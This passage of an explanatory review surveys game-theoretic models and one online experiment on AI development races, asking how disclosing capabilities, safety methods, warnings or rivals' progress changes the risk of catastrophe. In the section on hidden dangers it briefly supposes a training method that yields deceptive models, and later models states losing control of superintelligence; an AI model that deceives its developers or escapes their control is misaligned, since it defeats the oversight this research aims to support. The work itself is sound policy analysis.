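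The abstract of the 2013 paper says less carefully, as a general result, that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) repeated this in the journal version, but said that any practical lesson depends on whether the results hold in more realistic models. The formulas show that no information is the safest of the three conditions. In 2013, Armstrong and his coauthors could reasonably compare that condition to real AI research, because people knew what staff and money they had but not whether these would get them anywhere near advanced AI. A company that tests its own models today can't return to that condition. It can only move the race between private and public information by withholding or disclosing its results, and which of those is safer depends on enmity and *μ*. The body of the paper accordingly suggests that teams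 share more where capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep their knowledge to themselves otherwise. It adds that such secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to achieve.

In the model, disclosing capabilities changes only what the teams know. Sharing code could also narrow the lead or bring in new teams, and under public information either change increases the risk. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Under private information, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough, because a weak team is then less likely to come first. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

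### Nothing to learn about the danger

Every team in this model knows from the start that a safety of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster. Teams can't learn anything about the danger from a rival's disclosure, because public information covers only who is ahead and by how much. The model therefore quantifies the harm from openness about capabilities without testing Bostrom's claim that such openness improves foresight.

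The model can still be used to estimate how much disclosure must teach the teams about the danger to offset any risk it adds. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, disclosure raises the risk of disaster from 0.33 to 0.42. What the teams learn about the danger would have to prevent one disaster in five to offset that increase. With *μ* = 4 instead, it would have to prevent nearly two in three. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, disclosure would reduce the risk even if nobody learned anything about the danger.

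*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that includes foresight. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its capability stays below the highest level it can handle safely. The developer needs risk evaluation to track and forecast both its capability and that limit, and restraint to hold back when it is about to pass the limit. Better foresight would improve risk evaluation, while a race makes restraint harder. Armstrong and colleagues in effect assume perfect risk evaluation, so the teams in their model can fail only at restraint.

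Their teams also choose once, all at the same time, so a leader can't pause after seeing how far behind the others are, and no team can respond to a rival's choice. These models also have no delay in information, unlike the more recent model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. Some work based on the 2013 model doesn't compare the public condition with the others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers only the public condition for ease of exposition, so we can't learn from its results what secrecy would change.

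### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This makes close races extremely dangerous, because a tiny cut in safety can decide who wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the model so that luck affects who wins and the loser can also cause a disaster.

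Their race has two states, which could also stand for two companies. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever its performance. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 2, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* approaches infinity, the leader becomes certain to win, and the model reduces to the one from 2013.

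Suppose two states are equally capable and both know it. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and a small cut of *ε* in safety raises that chance by *mε*/4. A win is worth *es* more than a loss, so the cut raises the state's expected payoff by *mεes*/4. It also lowers that payoff by *ε*/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = 2/(*em*). With an enmity of *e* = 0.9, both states therefore take every precaution until decisiveness, *m*, exceeds about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.56 at *m* = 4 and to 0.22 at *m* = 10, whereas in the 2013 model it would be zero.

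As in the original model, states that see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. When the race is less decisive, luck matters more and close rivals gain less by cutting safety, so the main danger of public information shrinks quickly. Under private information, a weak state doesn't know that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks. It also wins more often than it would in a decisive race, and then deploys an unsafe system. Risk therefore falls more slowly under private information as *m* declines.

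Emery-Xu and colleagues computed the risks for *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. At very low decisiveness, the race is safe whatever the states know. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first the most dangerous condition, and public information becomes the most dangerous at about *m* = 6. A preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives figures on either side of that point. At *m* = 4, the risk is 0.36 with private information and 0.31 with public. At *m* = 7, it is 0.45 with private and 0.47 with public. (The draft's proof gives the enmity as 0.2, but these results are possible only with the 0.9 used in its graph.)

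Public information is only slightly worse at *m* = 7, and the difference disappears again if decisiveness grows without limit. The risk under the 2013 formulas is then about 0.49 in both conditions. Public information is much worse only if *μ* is larger too, as in the table's row for *μ* = 4. No information remains the safest condition throughout. At the smaller *μ* and the same enmity, its risk is zero up to about *m* = 4.8, 0.11 at *m* = 10, and 0.20 in a completely decisive race.

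These results might explain why leading AI companies regularly published findings on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety. The 2013 model does not explain this pattern, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum. If technical progress is even moderately uncertain, companies that know they are close may decide that a small advantage isn't worth the risk of an accident. But companies might also invest in safety to protect their reputation or satisfy regulators, neither of which is in the model, so their behaviour is weak evidence that the race has been indecisive.

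The second change, which lets the loser's system cause a disaster too, adds risk in all three conditions. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, but its safety now depends partly on its rival's, so it takes fewer. The loser is also likely to be the weaker state, which tends to be less careful. In a completely decisive race with no information, *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.56 if winner and loser matter equally for safety. This version may describe AI better than one in which only the winner is dangerous, since a company in second place can also release an unsafe system.

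Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of revealing capabilities with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rapidly built up its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this buildup by credibly revealing what it had. By contrast, public knowledge of a close race led the United States to give its satellite programme higher priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States launched a satellite four months later.

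Neither case matches the model closely. Nobody in the model can deceive a rival, whereas the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the American error by boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The satellite race shows that a visible rival can make a country hurry, but it doesn't show that American engineers gave up safety to do so.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the no-information condition is at least as safe as the private-information condition, but they rely on computed examples to compare private with public information, because the public condition has no simple solution at ordinary levels of decisiveness. The switch at *m* = 6 therefore comes from one choice of *μ* and enmity. The model fixes in advance how much the states know, so it can't explain why a state would choose to disclose anything. In a preprint from August 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues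 also note that in the model each extra unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount, and states know exactly what their safety research achieves. Like the 2013 model, it therefore can't represent the discovery of a danger. In their forum summary, they advised readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### Is AI development decisive?

Decisiveness concerns who is likely to win, not how much the winner gains. Chance could largely decide a race for overwhelming military power, while the leader might always win a race to release a minor product. The size of the prize instead affects enmity, because losing is worse if the technology gives the winner more power. Enmity also depends on how hostile the rivals already are. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been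 Britain instead of Germany.

They concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, but the model's units make it easier to interpret. A team gains one point of score by dropping every precaution. If it did this against an equally capable and fully careful rival, it would win 99.8% of the time at *m* = 6, 88% at *m* = 2, and only 62% at *m* = 0.5. To apply this to an AI company, we would have to estimate how much its chance of winning would improve if it gave up its safety work. The improvement may be small if safety testing takes a few weeks and success depends mostly on computing power and on which research ideas work. It may be large if a safe version takes many months longer, as in Bostrom's example of the six-month delay.

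How a field makes progress also matters. According to Emery and colleagues, a race is likely to be decisive if developers can reach advanced AI by training known kinds of models with more data and computing power, especially if important abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. Every developer then knows how to proceed, and whoever is slightly ahead will probably finish first. If developers still need new ideas and have many to try, a weaker team may find the right one first. In 2022, Emery and colleagues saw evidence for both. More computing power was bringing large and fairly predictable gains, but economists had also found that researchers in many fields were becoming less productive as ideas grew harder to find. OpenAI's perplexity scores are similarly ambiguous, because a single measure of progress suggests that developers know how to proceed but does not show which abilities their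 models will gain.

Forecasts can also show how well developers understand what it takes to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long it still needed to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the race had become more decisive. For AI, we could ask several companies when they expect to reach a particular capability and check whether their answers converge over time. Because the companies might all be wrong in the same way, we would also have to check whether their forecasts came true.

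A more direct test would rank developers before a milestone and then record who reached it first. If the developer that was slightly ahead came first only a little more than half the time, that would mean luck matters a great deal. But there are few important milestones, and people can disagree about who was ahead, particularly when the best systems are still secret. To find *m*, we would also have to compare each lead with the time a developer could save by skipping its precautions. A two-month lead counts for much less if those precautions take a year than if they take two weeks.

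Developers act on how decisive they believe the race to be, whether or not they are right. The model assumes that both sides know *m*, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state might cut corners simply because it expects its rival to consider the race decisive. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can add to the danger. Their example in 2023 was large language models, and they cited experts who thought transformative AI was still decades away. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the outcome of a race between two countries likewise depends on technological uncertainty. As that uncertainty approaches zero, the smallest advantage guarantees victory.

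If decisiveness rises as a technology matures, as it did with the bomb, then openness about capabilities is safer early in a race than near its end. Bostrom made a similar distinction for openness about science and code. A developer could therefore publish its capabilities now and stop once the route to advanced AI becomes clear. But its rivals would notice that it had stopped, and they might reasonably conclude that it believes the race is nearly over.

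## Models of shared safety knowledge and of watching rivals

In the models described so far, teams can learn only how capable they and their rivals are. Real developers also learn from one another how to make a system safer, which approaches have failed, whether a rival has slowed down, and how likely anyone is to succeed. Researchers have modelled each of these, and in the models some kinds of information make a race safer while others speed it up.

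### Safety methods and risk compensation

AI could remain as dangerous as before even if every company learned of a breakthrough that made it much cheaper to build AI that does what its designers intend. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe explained how in a 2022 working paper. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned their safety-performance tradeoff model into an interactive web application. In the model, companies compete to build a new technology. Each picks a point on a curve showing the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if it avoids a disaster.

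A shared safety method makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets a company add performance while giving up less safety. Each company therefore has a reason to push performance further, and to expect its rivals to do the same. This is risk compensation, or taking more risk because a protective measure has reduced the danger. It usually cancels only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets. According to Modeling Cooperation, competition, a lack of regulation, and the fact that much of the damage would fall on outsiders all tend to make it stronger.

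A small example shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Two equal companies compete, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Every unit of performance adds *h* to the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster. A company values a safe win at 1 and everything else at 0, so if its performance is *p* and its rival's is *q*, its expected payoff is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *hp*).

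When the two companies perform equally well, a small increase in one company's performance raises this payoff at a rate of (1 − *hp*)/(4*p*) by improving its chance of winning, and lowers it at a rate of *h*/2 by increasing the danger. The two effects balance when *hp* = 1/3, so the risk of disaster is one in three whatever *h* is. If a new method halves *h* from 0.1 to 0.05, both companies double their performance from 3.3 to 6.7 and the risk does not change.

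This continues until the companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. If the boundary in the example is 10, the companies reach it when *h* has fallen to 0.033. After that they can no longer trade safety for performance, so each improvement lowers the risk, to 20% at *h* = 0.02 and 10% at *h* = 0.01. Small advances in safety may therefore not reduce the risk until they add up to a large one.

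Shared safety methods reduce risk most dependably among companies that care least about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. If the two companies in the example ignored disasters, they would choose a performance of 10 from the start, and halving *h* from 0.1 to 0.05 would cut the risk from 100% to 50%, though they would still be more dangerous than the careful pair. The careful pair would benefit more from reducing the rivalry. If each company valued the other's safe win half as much as its own, the risk would be 20% instead of 33%, again whatever *h* is, as long as they stay below the boundary.

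The safety-performance tradeoff model leaves out the possibility that a safety method also helps researchers move the boundary outwards. If it did, some risk compensation would occur even there. In some versions of the model, a safety method can raise the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a method that works equally well at all levels of performance and a particular rule for who wins.

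Unlike a method, a warning changes what companies believe about the danger without changing the danger itself. If the companies in the example think *h* is 0.05 when it is really 0.1, they choose a performance of 6.7 and run a risk of 67%. Publishing the true figure would cut that to 33%. But if they think *h* is 0.1 when it is really 0.05, they run a risk of only 17%, and publishing the true figure would double it.

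If *h* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.1, and the companies know this but not which value is correct, both choose 4.4. The risk is then 44% in the dangerous case and 22% in the safer one, or 33% on average. Once they learn the true value, the risk is 33% in both cases, so the average does not change. Foresight makes them more careful in the dangerous case, as Bostrom hoped, but less careful in the safer one. In this example, it lowers the average risk only if developers are too optimistic beforehand. Bostrom and Christiano both had reasons to expect such optimism.

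### Deploying before the risks are clear

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, calculated that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be wrong, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports that the physicists went on worrying until the first test in 1945, which they carried out anyway. Fear of a German bomb had helped to drive the project, although Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

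Stafford and colleagues model this kind of decision as a race between two states to deploy a technology first. Each state's knowledge has three levels, and in every period it has some chance of moving up one. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Both states lose 1 if there is a disaster, and a state loses *e* if its rival wins the race. Here *e* is the state's enmity towards its rival and is always less than 1.

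In one of their numerical examples, a state at the second level can deploy the weaker version, which causes a disaster 5% of the time, wins 45% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The most capable version achieves nothing only 5% of the time but is more dangerous. A simplified, one-round version of the decision shows how making the most capable version safer can increase the risk of disaster. If the rival wins safely whenever the state's attempt achieves nothing, and enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has an expected loss of 0.2 (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3). When the most capable version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, its expected loss is 0.215, so the state deploys the weaker one and the risk is 5%. If safety research reduces that 20% to 18%, the expected loss falls to 0.195, so the state switches to the most capable version and the risk rises from 5% to 18%. Research would have to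 bring the most capable version's chance of disaster below 5% to make the risk lower than it was at the start.

The same kind of jump occurs in the full model. With enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, Stafford and colleagues find that both states always deploy their most capable version once its risk is below about 17%. Below that level, further safety research only reduces the danger. Bitter rivals reach this point at a higher risk. In the one-round version with an enmity of 0.6, the state uses the most capable version at any risk below 32%, so a safety improvement can do less to reduce its caution.

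They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A hostile state that is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting corners, and if it catches up, it has less reason to do so. If the trailing state is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance of winning, it takes fewer risks while behind, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. Sharing science with a capable and hostile state that is behind might therefore reduce the risk, though states in this model catch up only through their own research.

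These results depend on states learning more over time, so that a state that waits can deploy more safely. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so their figures describe rivals who coordinate as well as they can. Both states also know the exact risk of every version. Like the physicists in 1945, they may deploy a version even though they understand that something could go wrong.

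### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also offer its knowledge in return for a promise. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to develop them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a similar bargain could prevent a race for transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation between states.

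In one model, two states do research, and one starts ahead. Discoveries come at random, and nobody knows which will lead to transformative AI. Each state that does research may also cause a failure that harms both. The states can agree that the leader will pass on one unit of its older knowledge whenever it discovers something new, and that the laggard will do no research. If either breaks the agreement, both race from then on.

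The laggard gives up the chance to be first but gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both states also benefit from fewer failures. If each state that does research has a 10% chance of causing a failure in each period, two racing states cause one every five periods on average, while a single leader causes one every ten. The laggard uses only what the leader has already tested, so it doesn't repeat the leader's mistakes.

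Paying the laggard to stop racing would not work as well as sharing knowledge. The laggard could take a single payment and then return to the race. If the leader promised regular payments, it would have no reason to continue them once the laggard had fallen too far behind to be a threat, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word.

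Whether both states agree to share knowledge instead of racing depends on the gap between them. In one example, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if they share it. Being first to transformative AI is worth 1 per period, and coming second is worth −4. If the leader is one unit ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more units ahead, it is confident of winning and won't share. Both states cooperate only when the gap is two units. If ordinary advances are worth much less, a large enough gap prevents a race, but if they are worth too much, no gap can prevent one.

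The treaty's record offers some support for this. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Stafford and Trager credit civilian assistance with helping to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, but they acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also played a part, and that critics think the assistance helped spread weapons technology.

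Unlike publication, this kind of sharing is conditional. A leader that had already published its discoveries would have nothing left to trade. The bargain also requires each side to know something about what the other is doing. Both are fully informed in the basic model, but Stafford and Trager report that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. They argue that a laggard would have to hire people and acquire resources to cheat on a large scale, and that others would notice. That argument is weaker if AI agents do much of the research, because a laggard could then expand its work without hiring anyone, though it would still need computing power.

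### Dead ends and hidden dangers

A rival that gets tested technology avoids some mistakes, but a developer may prefer to let its rival make them. Firms usually patent and advertise their successes, but they don't have to announce that an idea failed. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2016), the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu model two firms that can each follow a safe line of research or a risky one that may turn out to be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end moves to the safe line without telling its rival, because the rival won't compete with it on the safe line while still working on the risky one.

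Suppose one firm has found a dead end, and a second firm would need to spend another $6 million to find it too. Announcing the dead end would save the second firm that $6 million, but the first firm would lose a head start worth $2 million. The first firm therefore keeps quiet, and together the two firms are $4 million worse off than if it had made the announcement. Akcigit and Liu also point out that a firm that hears nothing from its rival can't tell whether the rival is still trying or has secretly given up. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the rival has given up, so firms may abandon a promising line too early.

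Akcigit and Liu also design a central scheme that rewards firms for reporting their findings promptly. In the example, both firms would be better off if the second paid the first any amount between $2 million and $6 million. The second firm would need a way to check the first firm's report, though, because a dishonest rival could sell it a false report that a promising idea had failed.

A hidden danger resembles a hidden dead end in some ways. A developer that discovers that a training method produces deceptive models has spent resources to learn this, and rivals who don't know it may lose time or have an embarrassing accident. Unlike a dead end, a dangerous method may still produce a profitable system. The developer that discovered the danger may therefore want to keep using the method, and disclosure would then alert regulators and customers to the danger in its own product. Its rivals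 may also keep using the method after hearing the warning, whereas no firm knowingly continues down a dead end.

A firm that uses a method another firm has found to be dangerous may not learn of the danger until it harms people who had no part in the decision, whereas a firm that repeats another's dead end wastes its own money and finds out when the idea fails.

That harm can also give the first developer a reason to share a warning. Suppose a warning would make an accident at a rival ten percentage points less likely but cost the developer $2 million in lost advantage. The warning is worth giving if the accident would cost the developer itself more than $20 million. An accident that led to a ban on the whole industry's products might easily cost that much, whereas one that only drove away the rival's customers would benefit the developer. Developers therefore have a stronger private reason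 to share warnings about dangers that would hurt all of them than about flaws that would mainly hurt a competitor and its users. Whether AI developers behave this way has to be checked against their actual disclosures.

### Seeing a rival stop

Developers may keep racing even when they all know about a danger, because none wants to stop alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how the decision to stop or continue depends on what firms can see.

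In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits, rises as the technology advances. Only the more advanced firm adds to the hazard, which disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race has a limit. With its rival's technology frozen at its current level, a firm would continue only as long as the percentage gain in its profits from further progress exceeded the chance that the hazard would end them. Once that is no longer true, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this, face the same calculation and stop too, so neither firm goes past that point in any equilibrium.

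But the limit may be far from safe. Suppose development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.5 a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25, while the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. With instant observation, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* imply that both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, after about 2.3 years. By then there is a 53% chance that a disaster has already happened. The firms would earn more if they could agree to stop together when the hazard reached 0.25, because when both develop, each firm's profits rise at a rate of only 0.25 a year (0.5 minus 0.25). They would then stop after about seven months, with a 12% chance of a disaster by that point.

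Delay makes things worse. If a firm takes some random time to notice that its rival has stopped, the firm that stopped first falls behind and remains exposed to a disaster that its rival may cause in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same profit rates, a discount rate of 0.1 a year and a constant hazard of 1 a year, so that an endless race leads to disaster after one year on average. Racing forever is worth 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, whereas stopping together would be worth 10 years. Stopping first is worth 4.7 years of profit if the rival notices after one year on average, but only 0.96 if it takes 30 years. When the average delay exceeds 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, although stopping together remains possible.

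The firms can tolerate such a long delay only because the hazard is so extreme. At a hazard of 0.6, the break-even delay falls to seven years. With shorter delays both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and keep a slightly better technology, so they overshoot the limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay once monitoring is fast enough.

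Faster news can do harm, however, if firms don't trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival may never stop, whatever happens. Two firms that plan to stop on the same day are then tempted to keep going until they have proof that the other has stopped, and with quick news they don't have to wait long for it. In the example with a hazard of 1, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Below seven months, a rational rival would react so quickly that a firm does better by stopping first. A modest increase in transparency could therefore end an informal understanding to stop together without making news fast enough to give either firm a reason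 to stop first.

The limit on the race depends on the assumption that stopping removes the danger. If the technology remains dangerous after development ends, a firm weighs the benefit of continuing only against the risk that continuing adds. A severe hazard that no longer grows therefore can't stop the race, and a higher background risk can even prolong it, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect. Proof that existing systems are very dangerous might then make developers less careful, unless it also showed that the next system would be worse. The limit also depends on firms never restarting. If they could, the threat to resume might prolong the race or help firms stop earlier.

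### Hidden progress inside companies

AI companies usually have more capable systems internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh consider this gap in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can slow down, pause and resume development. In their model, the danger comes from being ahead of safety research, which advances at a constant speed. Existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up. Firms can avoid the danger by what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety research advances.

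Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. If safety research advances half as fast as firms can, and profits respond to progress at the same rates as before, firms can't sustain pacing when the hazard of running ahead is below 0.125 a year, because the profits from racing are worth the risk to them. Between 0.125 and 0.25, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Above 0.25, if firms can see each other's progress immediately, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to always go at full speed, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

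A lag between internal progress and release makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead in secret. If progress takes 14 months to become visible, that lead can reach seven months' worth of full-speed development. For a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, the formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* give the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard of running ahead of safety (per year) | Longest lag |
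|---|---|
| 0.12 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.13 | About 3 months |
| 0.15 | About 14 months |
| 0.20 | About 4.5 years |
| 0.25 | Pacing survives any lag |

The profit rates are illustrative, so the lags are not estimates for real companies. But they show that information about danger and information about rivals can partly substitute for each other. Firms that see each other's progress a year late will race if they believe the hazard is 0.13, but can hold back if they believe it is 0.15.

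Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that follows a company's internal research. The evaluator would need to reveal only how far a model has progressed, not how it works. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, rivals observe progress exactly, even if late, and respond to any departure from the agreed pace by racing. A real evaluator might mistakenly report a departure, and rivals following this strategy would then start the race that the evaluator was meant to prevent.

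Firms in these models can respond when they see a rival's progress, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, so openness about capabilities can support restraint by making cheating visible. Seeing that progress doesn't help them foresee a disaster, because they know the hazard from the start.

### Doubt about reaching the goal

A developer may also learn from others how likely its own effort is to succeed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint, models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be catastrophic for both states. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. *C* is the harm from the catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

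What the paper calls technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much a state gains by racing. If two equally capable states compete and only one races, the racer wins 82% of the time at *σ* = 0.1 and 68% of the time at *σ* = 0.2. Greater uncertainty makes the sprint less rewarding, so a smaller catastrophe is enough to deter it. For equally capable states and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

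| Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *C* of at least 1.6 | *C* of at least 8.9 |
| 0.2 | *C* of at least 0.8 | *C* of at least 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. With moderate uncertainty, both states would pause without trust if they thought a catastrophe was three times as bad as a safe win was good. With low uncertainty, states with the same belief would need an agreement.

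The authors interpret *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, though, somebody always wins, and *σ* is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model. Greater doubt about feasibility would reduce the expected gain from racing and the expected harm in the same proportion, because if superintelligence were impossible, nobody would win and nobody would lose control of it. A state would then change its choice only if racing had other costs, such as the money spent on it.

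The result still supports Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about exaggerated claims that progress is certain, which would make a sprint look more worthwhile. By contrast, credible evidence that developers could lose control would make states see a catastrophe as more harmful, and so widen the range of conditions in which they pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites opinion polls, expert statements and new government institutes as signs that states increasingly see it this way. But the model treats this harm, *C*, as a fixed number that both states share, so it can't show what happens when one state believes a warning and the other does not.

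### Information that favours restraint

In most of these models, evidence that a technology is more dangerous than developers thought favours restraint. It leads states to deploy a weaker version, makes firms stop earlier, and lets them keep a safe pace even when they learn about their rivals more slowly. The main exception is when the danger remains whether or not anyone stops. Bostrom meant this kind of evidence by foresight about risk, but the modellers assumed that everyone already had it.

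Prompt and reliable news that a rival has stopped, or has secretly sped up, usually helps because it makes restraint less risky. Slightly improving slow monitoring may not be enough, particularly between rivals with little trust. Safety methods are usually worth sharing, but if developers are holding back because of the danger, a minor safety improvement may only lead them to pursue more performance. Tested technology can reduce accidents, and an owner who hasn't already given it away can trade it for a promise of restraint. News that the goal is within reach, or that two rivals are nearly level, is the most likely to increase the danger.

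## Experiments and simulation games

The race models assume that developers work out their best response to whatever they learn, but people in experiments do not always do so.

### A race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report an online experiment in which pairs of people played rival technology companies. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

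In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each in a round and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, giving an expected length of nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

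Unsafe choices could cost a winner everything. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing all its earnings from the race. A player who lost the race faced no setback. For players who make the same choice in every round, the rules give these average earnings in points:

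| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe, but at 60% and 90% they earn much less. However, if a rival always chooses Unsafe, a player earns more by doing the same than by always choosing Safe, even at 90%.

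Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would choose Unsafe less often when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. The difference in risk may not explain this, because the groups played at different times and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% group and 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race.

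The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. Some of this difference may reflect pairs in which both players happened to favour Unsafe throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a model that allows for such pairs. In that model, when a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by a factor of only 1.3, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The factor was 1.9 in a similar model that did not allow for such pairs.

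The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for a player one step behind as for a player who was level. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice of the game. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated chance of choosing it again was slightly higher for those who were ahead. The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of position from temperament. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so those in front tended to be the ones who favoured it. A better test would give a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start.

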